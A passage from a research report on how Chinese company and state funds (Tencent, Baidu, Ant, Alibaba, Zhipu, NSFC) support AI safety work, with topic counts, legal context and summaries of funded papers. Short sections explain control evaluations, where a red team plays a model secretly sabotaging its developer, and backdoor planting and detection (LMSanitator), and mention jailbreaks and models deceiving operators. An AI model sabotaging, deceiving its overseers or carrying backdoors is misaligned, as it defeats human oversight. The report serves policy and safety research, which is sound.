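| Huawei Populus (software), 2023 | Not stated | 400,000–600,000 | Not stated | Normally source code | CCF |

Grant size probably matters more for the research than for the academic's career. Fuzhou University requires a company's science project to be worth 750,000 yuan before treating it like a basic state grant for young scientists, and even Huawei's largest grant is smaller than that. But 600,000 yuan can pay for several students and some equipment, while 80,000 yuan might cover little more than one student's work. An academic with an NSFOCUS grant would very likely need either other money to meet the targets or a topic on which their group had already made progress.

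Freedom to publish is harder to compare because the agreements grantees sign are not public. The guides for Baidu, Alibaba, Ant, Zhipu and NSFOCUS do not give the company a right to block papers, and all five list papers as an expected result or set rules for acknowledging the fund in them. Baidu's terms are the most favourable to open research because grantees have to release something. NSFOCUS also encourages publication by requiring a joint paper, but its staff would presumably have a say in the text as co-authors.

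Negotiating ownership, as academics do with Ant and Alibaba, could leave them better or worse off than a fixed three-way split. A well-known professor might keep all the rights, but a young lecturer who needs the money has little bargaining power with a large company.

As with the Rhino-Bird Fund, the confidentiality agreements are a bigger concern for safety research. Baidu's open-source rule might not help, because a grantee who found a serious weakness in one of Baidu's models could satisfy the rule by releasing a harmless tool without disclosing the weakness.

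The results a fund requires affect what research academics propose. Numerical targets work well when everyone agrees on how to measure success, as with the share of phishing sites a program catches, but badly for exploratory questions, such as whether a model would deceive its operators in a situation nobody has tested. A cautious applicant will avoid such questions if the contract requires 90% accuracy within a year. Baidu's and Zhipu's looser terms leave more room for research that might fail.

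The sponsor's business also affects which results it would welcome. Companies that develop models, such as Baidu and Zhipu, gain from research that makes their models more reliable, but they could lose customers if a study publicly demonstrated the models' faults. A security company such as NSFOCUS can sell tools that find faults in other companies' models, so it might be more willing to fund research on attacks, although it would also want to own the tools.

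A company's main business is only a rough guide to what research it will fund, especially now that so many of these companies develop large models. Ant and Alibaba mainly need their platforms to work, so they have strong reasons to fund research on fraud, recommendations and customer service. But Ant's 2026 call also included research on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, and Huawei's software topics involved its own language models.

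## What do the companies' calls ask for under the name of safety?

The companies mostly ask for help protecting their own products. Six topic lists for the funds of Tencent, Zhipu, Baidu and Ant, dating from 2022 to 2025, contain 198 topics. About 29 of these concern safety in the broadest sense of *anquan*, and 19 of those are security work, such as catching fraud gangs or computing on encrypted data. No topic has alignment as its main subject, and none is about how to supervise an AI system that might work against its operators, or how to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon.

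### How to sort the topics

Searching the lists for *anquan* would give the wrong answer because the word also appears in projects unrelated to AI safety. In the 2024 list for Baidu's fund, the CCF uses it for a fluid dynamics project on helping large vehicles, probably missiles, reach the surface safely after an underwater launch.

It works better to read each topic's title and stated aim. Here a topic counts as safety work if its main aim is to prevent attacks, forbidden or deceptive content, false output or harmful behaviour by AI, or to make a model's decisions understandable. Each one then goes into the class that best fits its aim:

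- **Content:** finding forbidden material, or telling AI-made or altered media from real media
- **Product security:** protecting the company's software, accounts, payments and data from attackers, including work on privacy
- **Reliability:** getting AI systems to make fewer false statements or other errors when nobody is attacking them
- **Robustness:** keeping a model working properly when someone tries to fool or break it
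- **Alignment and oversight:** alignment, interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), supervision of AI systems, and tests for dangerous capabilities

Ordinary gains in accuracy or speed don't count as safety, and neither does "alignment" when it means matching pictures to text, as it often does in these lists.

The table covers the Rhino-Bird lists for 2022 and 2025, the CCF's list for Zhipu, Baidu's lists for 2023 and 2024, and the titles in AntTech's announcement of Ant's 2025 call. The last column counts topics that have another main aim but include safety among their suggested research directions.

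| List | Topics | Content | Product security | Reliability | Robustness | Alignment and oversight | Safety total | Safety as a side direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent 2022 | 35 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Zhipu 2022 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Baidu 2023 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Baidu 2024 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tencent 2025 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
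| Ant 2025 | 50 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | unknown |

By this count, the calls listed 9 safety topics out of 50 in 2022, 1 of 31 in 2023, none of 28 in 2024 and 19 of 89 in 2025. The lists for each year come from different companies, so these figures do not show a trend. Safety topics made up 17% of Tencent's own list in 2022 and 18% in 2025.

Ant's row is the least certain because it is based on titles alone. It leaves out bug-checking for an operating system and fast arithmetic circuits for encryption. Including them would bring Ant's total to about 18.

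### Tencent's 2025 list

Tencent's 2025 list has seven safety topics. Five are in a field called "security and quantum computing", where the sixth topic is quantum theory. The other two are under large models and generative AI.

Tencent's content-review topic is the most detailed request for content safety. It describes how a person skims a news article for its subject, reads it closely for harmful material, compares what they find with the rules, and then decides what kind of harm it contains. Tencent wants a language model that reasons through similar steps before judging a text, keeps its reasoning short and readable, and skips it when a case is easy. Users would see the reasoning, which could help them understand why the platform removed their post.

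Under the topic on AI-made content, academics could build a detector that separates AI-made media from real media, find ways to stop users from generating risky content, or help an image generator understand what a user wants, which is ordinary product improvement. For the work on risky content, Tencent says it wants the output to be more "compliant", which suggests that it has regulators in mind.

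Four topics are about product security:

- **Hunting for intruders:** academics would build a graph of which events on a computer caused which others, and use it to reconstruct attacks that ordinary detection misses.
- **Finding criminal gangs on WeChat:** a language model would help analyse the links between accounts, because gangs keep changing their methods and networks.
- **Identity for AI agents:** academics would design cryptographic identities for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, as well as ways for agents to check each other's identity and for someone to revoke it.
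- **Defending CAPTCHAs:** these are the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Large models can now imitate human behaviour and read distorted images, so Tencent wants to know what they still find hard and how to make attacks expensive.

The agent topic is the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. Tencent warns that agents without proper identity checks could cause injury, death and loss of property. Passwords, certificates and fingerprints were designed mainly for people using a central platform, so they may not suit large numbers of agents working together. But an identity check only establishes which agent is acting, not whether its goal is harmful.

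Tencent's reliability topic is about language models inventing false statements, called hallucinations, in long texts such as film scripts. Scripts are usually fiction, but they still have to be consistent with themselves and with any facts they use. Tencent suggests controlling the text as the model generates it, looking up information, or editing wrong facts stored in the model's parameters. It says hallucinations could create legal and ethical risks.

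Six other topics include some safety work among their suggested directions. Two of them, on medical models and on models that search for information before answering, list reducing hallucinations. One on paying by palm scan covers rejecting fake hands by checking their material, veins or pulse. Another, on agents that operate a web browser, includes a secure environment to run them in. One on arranging images includes ways to make the model's reasoning visible.

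Alignment with people appears as a research direction only in the remaining topic, which concerns AI agents that make decisions. Its aim is to give these agents the general problem-solving ability of language models, and "human preference alignment" is one of four suggestions, with no further explanation. An academic could use the topic to study how agents come to pursue the wrong goals, but Tencent probably meant agents that behave the way users like.

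No title mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. But Tencent says at the top of the list that applicants may go beyond the suggested directions. Someone who wanted to study jailbreaks could therefore try to fit them into the content-review topic, for example by testing whether a hostile text can get the reviewing model to approve it.

### How Tencent's topics changed from 2022

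In 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, Tencent asked for work closer to mainstream AI safety research than anything in the 2025 list. One of the six directions it suggested under the topic of text generation was to analyse the models themselves, including their interpretability, their robustness, and ways to attack and defend them. This was only one direction in one of 35 topics, so its absence in 2025 is weak evidence that Tencent lost interest.

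Two of the 2022 topics had interpretability as a main aim, so they appear in the table's last class, alignment and oversight. One was on medical AI, where Tencent said doctors struggled to use tools that couldn't explain their decisions. The other was on detecting unusual activity in large payment networks and providing evidence of why the model had flagged it. Neither was about whether a model had goals of its own. The payments topic could equally count as product security, which would leave only one of the 198 topics in the alignment and oversight class.

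A second medical topic in 2022 listed explainability, fairness and privacy as suggested research areas. In its 2025 medical topic, Tencent asked for models that show their reasoning and hallucinate less, and did not mention fairness or privacy.

The security topics were similar in both years. In 2022 Tencent wanted to use deep learning to detect attacks, find flaws in compiled programs, and protect encryption keys on untrusted devices. The one content topic covered both digital watermarks (hidden marks that identify a file's origin) and ways to detect edited video.

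No complete Rhino-Bird topic list for 2023, 2024 or 2026 seems to be online. The guide by CCF and Tencent (2023) put that year's topics in a separate annex. For 2026, HKUST names three of the seven areas: foundation models, autonomous and multi-agent systems, and the construction of trusted data. Any of these could include safety research. Multi-agent work, for example, might study agents that deceive each other, but it might equally study how agents can divide up a task more efficiently.

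The CCF's 2020 guide lists information security as one of the areas the fund would connect with AI, along with health care, energy and materials. Tencent's interest in security is therefore older than its interest in large language models.

### Zhipu and Baidu

Zhipu, whose business is large models, asked more directly about their faults. Three of the 15 topics in its 2022 call concern reliability or robustness. In the first, on robustness, Zhipu described weaknesses in language models as a potential security threat. The second is about overconfidence, which occurs when a model should be unsure because a question is unlike anything in its training data, but gives a firm answer anyway. Zhipu suggested Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty as probabilities. In the third, it asked for better performance on tasks that depend on facts.

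The descriptions are only a few lines long, and the suggested direction for factuality does little more than repeat the title. This leaves academics a lot of freedom. It also makes it hard to tell how much Zhipu wanted research on attacks, since robustness can also mean coping with users' spelling mistakes.

Baidu asked for very little safety work. Its one safety topic in 2023 was training and running models on PaddlePaddle without leaking users' data. Academics could use encryption, or federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Another topic was a thorough set of tests for language models, but its description covers general ability and difficulty levels and does not mention safety.

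Baidu's 2024 call had 28 topics, counting its last category, which has no separate topics, as one. None had safety as its main aim, but the list includes the most explicit reference to alignment research in any of these calls. Under the training of foundation models, Baidu suggested work on new alignment algorithms, including "SuperAlignment", a name OpenAI had used for its programme on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

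But to succeed, research under this topic had to clearly improve results on at least 20 typical applications and work with Baidu's cloud platform. An algorithm that made a model more honest but no better at those applications might not pass. Baidu seems to have wanted alignment in the commercial sense of getting a model to follow instructions well.

In both years Baidu also wrote that good training data helps to keep a model consistent with human values, but it asked for data that would improve the model's results by at least 10% over a baseline. Some of the suggested methods could still be useful for safety. In 2024 they included training models to criticise answers and to find their own faults automatically. People could use a model trained to criticise answers to check the work of a more capable model.

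### Ant, Alibaba and the security specialists

Ant's 2025 topics reflect its need to move money and handle financial data safely. They include secure transactions on blockchains, protection against future quantum computers, and hardware for homomorphic encryption. Ant can use homomorphic encryption to analyse customers' data without decrypting it, but this does not make the model doing the analysis less likely to misbehave.

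The call's largest field, artificial intelligence, has 26 topics, and AI security is one of its themes. Judging by the titles, the clearest example is a project on face swaps and high-definition screens that fool checks for whether a real person is in front of the camera. This research would protect Ant's face recognition from fraud. Elsewhere in the call, a topic on verifying the reliability of "embodied" agents, such as robots, might be more relevant to AI safety, because a robot's mistakes can hurt people.

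Huawei's 2023 software call focused even more on security. At least five of its nine topics were about finding flaws or malicious code, or securing the interfaces through which programs exchange data (CCF). NSFOCUS made AI security one of the four fields in its 2024 call, alongside data security, cloud security, and attack and defence (CCF). These two calls are not in the table because a cybersecurity company would naturally put nearly all its money into security.

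Alibaba's calls include little on safety apart from the youth fund's project on tracing online videos. But the company's idea of safety is much broader. In the *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024), Alibaba Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, distinguish the safety of large models themselves from the use of large models to improve security. They list hallucinations, malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and easier cyberattacks among the new risks.

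Three of the seven safety topics on Tencent's 2025 list, on intruders, gangs and content review, use AI to guard against other threats. The other four deal with problems that AI creates or makes worse: hallucinations, AI-made media, agents with false identities and bots that can pass for people.

### The legal duties behind the content topics

Chinese law gives companies an urgent reason to fund research on content. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public is responsible, as the producer, for the content it generates. The measures forbid many kinds of output, including content that incites the overthrow of state power. If a company finds illegal output, it must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.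 Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to fix a problem or the case is serious.

The Cybersecurity Law also requires a large platform to stop the spread of banned material that it finds in users' posts. Tencent can therefore use a better content filter both in its own models and on WeChat.

The most detailed labelling rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025, a month after Tencent announced that year's winners. They require companies that generate content to add visible labels in many situations and a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label. If it is missing and the user hasn't declared the content AI-made, but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-made.

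This last duty is technically difficult because people can easily remove metadata, sometimes just by taking a screenshot. A platform therefore needs a way to recognise AI-made content from the content itself, which Tencent asks for in its 2025 topic. The government published the rules in March, about two months before the fund normally issues its call, so they very likely influenced the topic, although Tencent doesn't mention them in the description.

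The law may also have influenced the watermarking topic in 2022. Since January 2020, national rules on online audio and video had required clear labels on fake recordings made with deep learning. In January 2022 the government released a draft of broader rules on AI-made media, which took effect a year later. But Tencent gave other reasons, which were protecting creators' rights and recognising altered media. It mentioned legal compliance only in the same list's description of the topic on encryption keys.

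The 2023 measures also require providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, but they set no error rate, so companies have more room to decide what is good enough. Customers probably put more pressure on companies to be reliable than regulators do, especially in medicine and finance.

Companies would have reason to fund most of the product-security topics even without any law, because fraud and intrusions cost them money. None of these content and labelling rules requires a company to find out whether its model would deceive its operators or resist being shut down, so a company that funded such research would need another motive, such as concern about future models or its reputation among researchers.

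### How the topics compare with Open Philanthropy's

The main purpose of Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) was to fund AI safety research. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas, all meant to help make AI systems safer. By comparison, only seven of Tencent's 39 topics that year concerned safety, even under a very broad definition.

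The difference in numbers is not surprising, since Tencent runs a general computer-science fund. The topics themselves are a better comparison, because the two funders disagree about which failures need outside research.

Hallucinations are the clearest case. In its area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, Open Philanthropy wants cases in which a model competently pursues a goal its developer tried to forbid. It excludes work on models that merely hallucinate, misunderstand or make mistakes, because it expects developers to fix these failures anyway as they make their models more capable. Tencent's topic on film scripts and Zhipu's on factuality would therefore not qualify for that area. The exclusion is a reasonable way to direct charitable money, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce hallucinations, but it is less helpful to a hospital that wants to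 use a medical model now.

Open Philanthropy also says that in this area it cares more about safety, meaning violations that nobody is trying to cause, than about security. Most of Tencent's safety topics involve an attacker, such as a criminal gang or someone running bots.

Its area on control evaluations has no equivalent in the companies' lists. In a control evaluation, one team of researchers decides how an AI system would behave if it were secretly trying to sabotage its developer. Another team designs safeguards, such as having a second model check the work. The first team tries to carry out a harmful side task before the safeguards catch it. The result shows whether the safeguards would hold even if the model were untrustworthy. Tencent's project on agent identity would be little help in this test, because the saboteur is the developer's own model and has a valid identity.

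Another starred area is backdoors, where researchers train a model to misbehave when given a particular trigger and then test whether anyone can detect or remove the behaviour. A third is new ways to stop a model from breaking its rules even in the worst case, so that, for example, it never helps anyone make a bomb. Baidu's alignment topic is the closest in subject, but Baidu judges success by typical applications, so a model could improve on all 20 and still fail badly on a rare request.

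Some of the methods are similar even though the purposes differ. Open Philanthropy wants to make models forget dangerous knowledge, for example about viruses, so thoroughly that someone with full access to the model can't recover it. In the film-script topic, Tencent suggests editing a model's stored knowledge to correct wrong or outdated facts, with as little effect as possible on everything else. A researcher who could make such edits reliably would have learned something useful for removing dangerous knowledge, but would still have to show that the knowledge was gone and not just hidden.

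## Which trustworthy-AI and language-model safety projects have the funds supported?

The clearest example is a 2025 paper on why language models get confused, written by researchers at Renmin University of China and Alibaba and partly funded by Alimama's fund with the CCF. The funds have almost certainly supported many more trustworthy-AI projects, since Ant's fund alone had backed over 150 projects by 2025.

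Tracing a particular safety paper to an open call is much harder. The best evidence is an acknowledgement that names the fund, or a notice from a university or the CCF that names both the winner and the project. A company co-author is weaker evidence, because the same companies also pay for joint centres, contracts and internships. By this standard, some company-linked safety research, including Ant's work on alignment, can't yet count as open-fund research.

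### Alimama: finding out why a model is unsure

Developers commonly deal with overconfidence by getting a language model to reply "I don't know". That is the right reply to a question nobody can answer, such as what the weather will be in 2050, but it is unhelpful when the model could answer with some help. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, therefore tested whether models can tell what kind of help they need. They considered three causes of uncertainty, each with its own remedy:

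- **Missing documents:** the model should look for more information.
- **An ambiguous question:** the model should ask the user what they meant.
- **Limited ability:** the model should reason through the problem step by step.

The researchers built their test, ConfuseBench, from questions in five existing datasets, which cover general knowledge, requests to an assistant and the use of software tools. They first gave a model each question with documents that contained the answer. If it failed, they attributed the failure to limited ability. If it succeeded, they removed some of the documents at random, added others and tried again. They attributed a failure at this point to missing documents.

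One of the datasets already had ambiguous questions. For the other four, the researchers turned each question into a graph of the things it mentioned and the relationships between them. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o make the graph vaguer, for example by deleting descriptive words, and then turned it back into a question. They counted the new question as ambiguous if a model answered it incorrectly at first but correctly after a clarification.

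The final test had 650 questions: 250 with missing documents, 250 ambiguous ones and 150 that were too hard. Six models had to choose a remedy for each question and then use it, while GPT-4o simulated the user.

| Model | Chose the right remedy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% |
| Llama-3-70B | 41% |

These scores are poor. A program that labeled every question ambiguous would score 38%, and Llama-3-70B did no better than that on one of the five datasets.

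In most of their errors, the models mistook another problem for an ambiguous question. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of those with missing documents and 20% of those that were too hard. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 97%, 12% and 2%. For example, a model given a clear request for the best yoga class in New York and an irrelevant document about classes in London might ask whether the user meant London instead of searching again.

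Liu and colleagues then tried a less direct method. The model first writes a follow-up question about whatever is confusing it, and the answer to that question helps to identify the cause:

1. If the follow-up question has one factual answer, the model looks it up.
2. If several answers would fit, it asks the user.
3. If the follow-up question makes no sense or just repeats the original, the model has probably not understood the task, so it reasons step by step.

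They also trained models to write better follow-up questions using a method called InteractDPO, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse questions. The pairs come from exchanges with a search system or a user during training. They report that the method is effective.

The paper's scores for choosing a remedy are more trustworthy than its scores for the quality of the final answers. On two of the datasets, Qwen2.5-72B judged whether answers were correct and also got the highest score. It may have favoured answers like its own. The remedy scores don't have this problem, because the researchers compared each choice with a label they had already assigned. But all six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

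This is reliability research, with some value for AI safety in the narrow sense. A person supervising a model needs to know when a task is beyond its abilities, and these models rarely identified such tasks. The method would not help with a model that understands a task but hides what it is doing.

### How the Alimama project fits its call

The paper lists the CCF-ALIMAMA TECH Kangaroo Fund as its funder. This is almost certainly the fund that Alimama launched in May 2024, about 13 months before the paper came out. One of the fund's subjects was text generation that draws on specialist knowledge. The project fits this subject fairly well, since such a system needs a way to determine when to look something up.

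The project would have fitted Zhipu's 2022 call at least as well, because that call included overconfidence in language models as a topic. Someone who matched papers to funds by subject alone could easily credit the wrong company.

Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, which runs the company's main shopping sites in China, so the grant supported a close collaboration with the sponsor's staff. The results are also commercially useful to Alibaba, since customers would soon tire of a shopping assistant that kept asking needless questions.

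The researchers acknowledged money from the state, Huawei and a university as well as Alimama, so it is impossible to say how much of the work depended on the Kangaroo Fund.

### Ant's papers on security and trusted AI

Ant has publicised research much closer to mainstream AI safety. AntTech's *2024 Security and Trusted AI Research Highlights* describes 16 papers that the company's researchers and their partners published or had accepted that year. Nine are about product security, in the broad sense that includes privacy, and one is about making face recognition more accurate. The other six are about the behaviour of AI models or the detection of AI-made media:

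| Paper | Aim | Class |
|---|---|---|
| SOPHON | Make a released model hard to retrain for misuse | Robustness |
| LMSanitator | Find and remove hidden backdoors in language models | Robustness |
| Alchemy | Make a model resist attacks without using its original training data | Robustness |
| Course-Correction | Teach a model to correct itself when it produces harmful text | Alignment |
| DKCF | Make applications of large models more trustworthy in finance, health care and security | Reliability |
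| ProFake | Detect deepfakes in poor-quality images | Content |

Once a company releases a model publicly, anyone can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, and some people will do so for harmful purposes. The SOPHON team trained models to keep performing their original task while requiring much more computing power to fine-tune for misuse. According to AntTech, the protection held up against various fine-tuning attacks. It should deter casual misuse, although an attacker with a lot of computing power might still go ahead.

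Course-Correction is the only one of the 16 papers with alignment as its main subject. It deals with the tendency of models to keep writing something harmful once they have started. The researchers trained a model on synthetic examples of better and worse responses, which improved its ability to correct itself without making it perform worse overall. The training data was similar in form to the Alimama project's, but the aim was to prevent harm, whereas Liu and colleagues wanted more useful questions.

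LMSanitator defends against backdoors that an attacker plants in a general-purpose model before anyone adapts it to a task. A single attack of this kind could affect many later products, and Open Philanthropy marked backdoors as a priority area in its 2025 call. The defence covers prompt-tuning, which takes little compute because it trains a small addition to the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. LMSanitator works backwards to find the outputs that the attacker planted, then monitors the model for them while people use it.

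The deepfake paper is closer to Ant's everyday needs. Compression and other damage can remove the small flaws that reveal a fake image, and images shared online have often lost quality. The ProFake team trained its detector progressively on images of different quality, which made it more reliable across compression levels.

Many of the nine security papers are about using AI on private data. For example, Nimbus lets one party run a language model on another's data without either revealing what they hold. It ran 2.7 to 4.7 times faster than earlier two-party systems, with less than 0.1% loss of accuracy. In another paper, researchers used 70,346 samples to test how well ChatGPT could help manage software vulnerabilities.

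### Did Ant's open fund pay for SOPHON?

It is unclear who funded SOPHON. Ant does not name a funder for any of the 16 papers on its list, so the list is not evidence that the open fund supported them.

Many of the papers seem to have come from continuing collaborations, since the same names recur. Haiqin Weng co-wrote six of them, including SOPHON and Course-Correction, with several different academic teams, and is therefore probably one of Ant's own researchers. Jiangyi Deng, Yanjiao Chen and Wenyuan Xu, who also worked on SOPHON, collaborated on Alchemy and on another of the papers, about using a language model to explain computer commands.

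Three papers on different subjects would be a lot for a one-year grant. But a grant could have paid for part of the work or started the collaboration, especially since Ant's fund lets grantees visit the company and their students intern there.

Ant may also have supported some of the papers through a more specialised fund. AntTech reported that in October 2024 Ant and the CCF announced the third phase of a fund for privacy computing (ways to analyse data without exposing it). Nimbus may have been funded in an earlier phase, but this is a guess based only on its subject.

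Course-Correction and SOPHON don't match any title in Ant's 2025 call, but papers from 2024 would have come from earlier calls, whose topics they may have matched. The two papers do show that Ant's researchers have worked on alignment and misuse, though Ant named neither in its 2025 call. Ant might see less need to advertise such work if its staff already know academics who do it.

### What university records add

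Professors' project pages sometimes list company funding that doesn't appear in any paper. The most relevant example is Professor Ding Ning's project at Xi'an Jiaotong University on evaluating and improving the safety of large models. The university lists it as a horizontal project funded by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from December 2024 to December 2025.

The title is closer to AI safety than almost any topic in the companies' calls. But the record lists the funding as a "school-enterprise cooperation project" and includes no mention of an open call, so ByteDance may have commissioned the work directly. The Chinese title also uses *anquan*, so the project could be about anything from forbidden content to data leaks.

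Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists a project on the secure joint training of large models, which probably means that several organisations train a model together while protecting their data. The page doesn't name a funder. The project ran from January to December 2024, about as long as a typical company grant, but those dates don't fit Tencent's or Baidu's funding calendar.

The same university also lists a joint research centre with Ant on AI and security, running from December 2023 to December 2026. In three years, academics and company staff could write several papers together without anyone applying to an open fund, so a paper with authors from Ant and Shanghai Jiao Tong could easily have come from this centre.

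### Topics that may have led to safety projects

The CCF's 2020 topic list for Ant's fund includes explainable machine learning for finance, which a bank might need to explain why it refused a loan. So Ant was asking for research on a form of interpretability in the fund's first year.

Tencent's 2023 topics are listed in an annex on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website. The first 11 topics under large models range from machine translation to video games, and only one has a title close to safety. It is about editing the facts stored in a pretrained model, which could make the model more reliable.

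A published topic is only weak evidence that a fund supported a project on it. At least two of Tencent's 2023 topics had no grantee, and fact editing may have been one of them.

A fund can also support research that is not on its topic list. Baidu's 2024 guide included "open" and "semi-open" projects as well as ones in set fields, according to the CCF. A Baidu grantee might therefore have studied jailbreaks or interpretability even though no listed topic had safety as its main aim.

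### Why grants are hard to trace

The funds' names cause many of the problems. Tencent's grantees are supposed to thank the "CCF-Tencent Open Fund", so a search for "Rhino-Bird" will miss grantees who follow this rule exactly and will also pick up grants from Tencent's other Rhino-Bird programmes. Translations such as "Hornbill Fund" and "Alibaba Mama Technology Fund" make the funds even harder to identify.

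A company's name in an acknowledgement can also be misleading. *Fake-HR1* (2026) describes using a model that handles both images and text to detect AI-made pictures, a topic that would suit several of the calls. The paper acknowledges the "Ant Group Research Intern Program" and the state science foundation's fund for young scientists. A careless search for Ant's research money would count this as an open-fund project, but Ant's support came through an internship scheme. The paper gives a grant number only for the state money, so readers can look up only that project.

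Databases of research papers could make the search easier, but they have had gaps. Until 2025, OpenAlex, a large open database, relied on funding information from Crossref, which registers publications and collects their details from publishers. If a publisher didn't supply the funder's name, OpenAlex could miss it even when the authors had thanked the fund in the paper. According to *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (2026), OpenAlex planned to start searching the full text of papers in 2026 and to collect grant records directly from funders.

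That should find more of the acknowledgements, but it won't fully solve the problem of names. OpenAlex defines funders as organisations, and a joint scheme isn't quite one. A Rhino-Bird grant might be listed under Tencent, the CCF or both, and each also gives or manages other grants.

Some projects produce no published paper. Under the CCF's 2021 topic list, for example, a grantee working on Ant's cloud systems could meet the target for papers with a submission that the conference rejected. Grantees may also deliver code or a prototype that only the company uses. This is especially likely for security work, since a company has reason to keep a weakness in its product secret. CCF and Tencent also required applicants to be able to sign a confidentiality agreement.

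The most reliable way to find more projects is to start with the grant winners and check whether their papers' acknowledgements credit the fund. For someone who won a Rhino-Bird grant in July 2023, the relevant papers would mostly have appeared between early 2024 and the end of 2025, allowing time for research and peer review. This method would miss patents and private results, but it doesn't rely on a database search for the fund's name.

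Even a clear acknowledgement only shows that the fund gave some support. Academics often thank several funders for one paper, as Liu and colleagues did, and rarely explain what each paid for. A small company grant might have covered a student's wages for the whole project or a few weeks of computing time at the end.

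## What other grants can pay for safety research in China?

Academics can still apply for state money if no company has listed their research question. An ordinary grant from the NSFC, the main state funder of basic research, is the most flexible option because applicants propose their own question. Some special state calls also cover AI safety, and one for 2024 explicitly mentioned alignment. In mixed schemes, the state runs the competition and companies supply money or questions, so an academic's question may again not be listed.

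### Ordinary grants and risky ideas

The NSFC's ordinary grants include the General Program and the Young Scientists Fund, and it took applications for both from 1 to 20 March 2026. Under its 2026 rules, applicants need some experience of basic research and either a doctorate, a senior professional title or recommendations from two senior researchers in their field. Most new lecturers in computer science would qualify. These are vertical grants, which usually count for more towards promotion.

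A newer scheme funds ideas that ordinary reviewers would probably reject. In 2026 the NSFC's information science department invited researchers to suggest "non-consensus" projects by 19 September. The scheme generally offers 1 million to 10 million yuan for up to five years, paid in stages that grow as the work progresses. Projects must be important, highly controversial and risky. Research on whether advanced models might work against their operators could fit, since experts disagree about how likely that is. But the grants are large, and a lecturer with a short research record would probably struggle to win one.

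### The 2024 call on alignment

The clearest state request for alignment research was the NSFC's 2024 call on generative AI, which listed aligning large models with human values and safety as one of six directions. The NSFC wanted methods that would generalise to new situations, withstand attacks and make models less harmful without making them less useful. None of the 198 company topics from 2022 to 2025 is as directly about alignment.

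Another direction was automatic evaluation. Academics would develop ways to score a model's output on qualities such as factual accuracy, logic and harmlessness, and build datasets for the tests. The other four directions covered how abilities emerge in large models, more efficient designs, cheaper training, and models for particular industries.

Applicants wrote their own titles and research questions within a direction, so someone could have proposed to study how a model comes to hide its goals, although the NSFC did not mention this topic.

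The NSFC planned to award six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan each under the call, so if it spread them evenly across topics, only one went to alignment. Applicants had five days in January 2024 to submit, and they needed a senior title, which at a university normally means being at least an associate professor. The title requirement excluded most of the people that Tencent's and Baidu's funds are for. It is unclear whether the NSFC repeated the call in 2025 or 2026.

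### The program on explainable AI

The NSFC has a separate program on explainable AI, meant to address deep learning's poor robustness, poor explainability and dependence on large amounts of data. The first two problems are close to safety, but most of the listed projects apply AI to science. The NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) includes projects on virtual cells and the diagnosis of rare diseases. In 2026 the NSFC added projects on fusion reactors and aircraft engines.

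The theory of how neural networks learn is more relevant. In 2025 academics could apply for a small "cultivation" grant to study grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The grant also covered research on how large models reason in steps or learn from examples in a prompt. A larger project in 2026 includes finding out why models come to rely on memory or reasoning, and testing this on models with at least a billion parameters. This work could help safety researchers and others who want to know why a model gives a particular answer.

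Neither round had a direction on alignment. The 2026 guide mentions safe decision-making only under world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop. A funded team must build a system that estimates its own uncertainty, plans around risks, and succeeds at least 85% of the time on three kinds of task, such as handling objects. This work could prevent accidents with robots, but it would not reveal whether a system was pursuing the wrong goal.

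The program is also hard for junior academics to use. Both rounds required applicants to have a senior title. The NSFC offered cultivation grants in 2025 but not in 2026, when the smallest grants were worth about 2 million yuan over three years.

### The national AI megaproject

The state also has a megaproject on new-generation AI, meant to bring China's AI to a world-leading level. Its first open round for 2026 focused mainly on using AI for science. Project leaders need a senior title or a doctorate, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026).

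Only one of the round's six tasks has safety as its main subject. The megaproject's office plans to fund three competing teams for it, out of at most 43 projects in the round. Each team must build tools to find and repair several kinds of error in scientific AI:

- invented facts and references
- explanations that sound consistent but contradict known science
- experiments that nobody could carry out
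- errors that grow as AI agents pass work to each other
- harm from outside tools that an attacker has tampered with

The targets are as specific as those in NSFOCUS's calls. The tools must catch at least 90% of false references and cut the average rate of hallucinations by at least 15% in the main uses, without weakening the model's general abilities. The teams must also use the tools in three fields of research. "Alignment" in the task's title means agreement with scientific mechanisms, not with human values.

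Another obstacle is that a project needs at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state. Few university groups could raise that much without backing from a company or a local government, and a company would presumably want a say in the research.

### Shanghai's call on large models

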